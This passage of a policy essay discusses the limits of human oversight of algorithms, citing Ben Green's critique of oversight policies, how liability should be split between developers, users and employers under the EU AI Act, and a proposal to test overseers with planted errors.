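Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, made a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because a human appears to be in charge, and they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the worker overseeing the algorithm. Johannes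 Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, likewise says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

The experiments support Green's first point in a weaker form. Overseers can do part of the job, and training or better displays sometimes help them do more, but nobody should assume they will catch most errors. His second point is about how institutions behave, which experiments on individual users can't test.

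In the example, users stop about 11% of the errors. If the company relied on them and put slightly less effort into preventing errors, letting its error rate drift from 5% to a little over 5.6%, as many errors would get through as at the original 5% rate with no user checking.

A warning doesn't have to reduce the developer's responsibility, because a law can require the warning and still make the developer pay for errors it could have prevented cheaply. On that principle, the train company should be responsible for a wrong deadline given by its chatbot, since it knows its own rules and can correct the answer for every passenger at once. The passenger should be responsible for giving the wrong ticket type. An employer may also be involved, and it decides how many outputs an overseer has to approve in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act because it places the explicit duty about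 automation bias on the provider, although the employer controls workload, a known cause of the bias.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify the choice and show evidence that people can oversee the system as planned, and the public should be able to review both. Applied to the AI Act, this would mean testing overseers with planted errors and publishing how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. An organisation that hadn't run such a test would have to show that its system would be safe enough even if *v* × *d* were zero.
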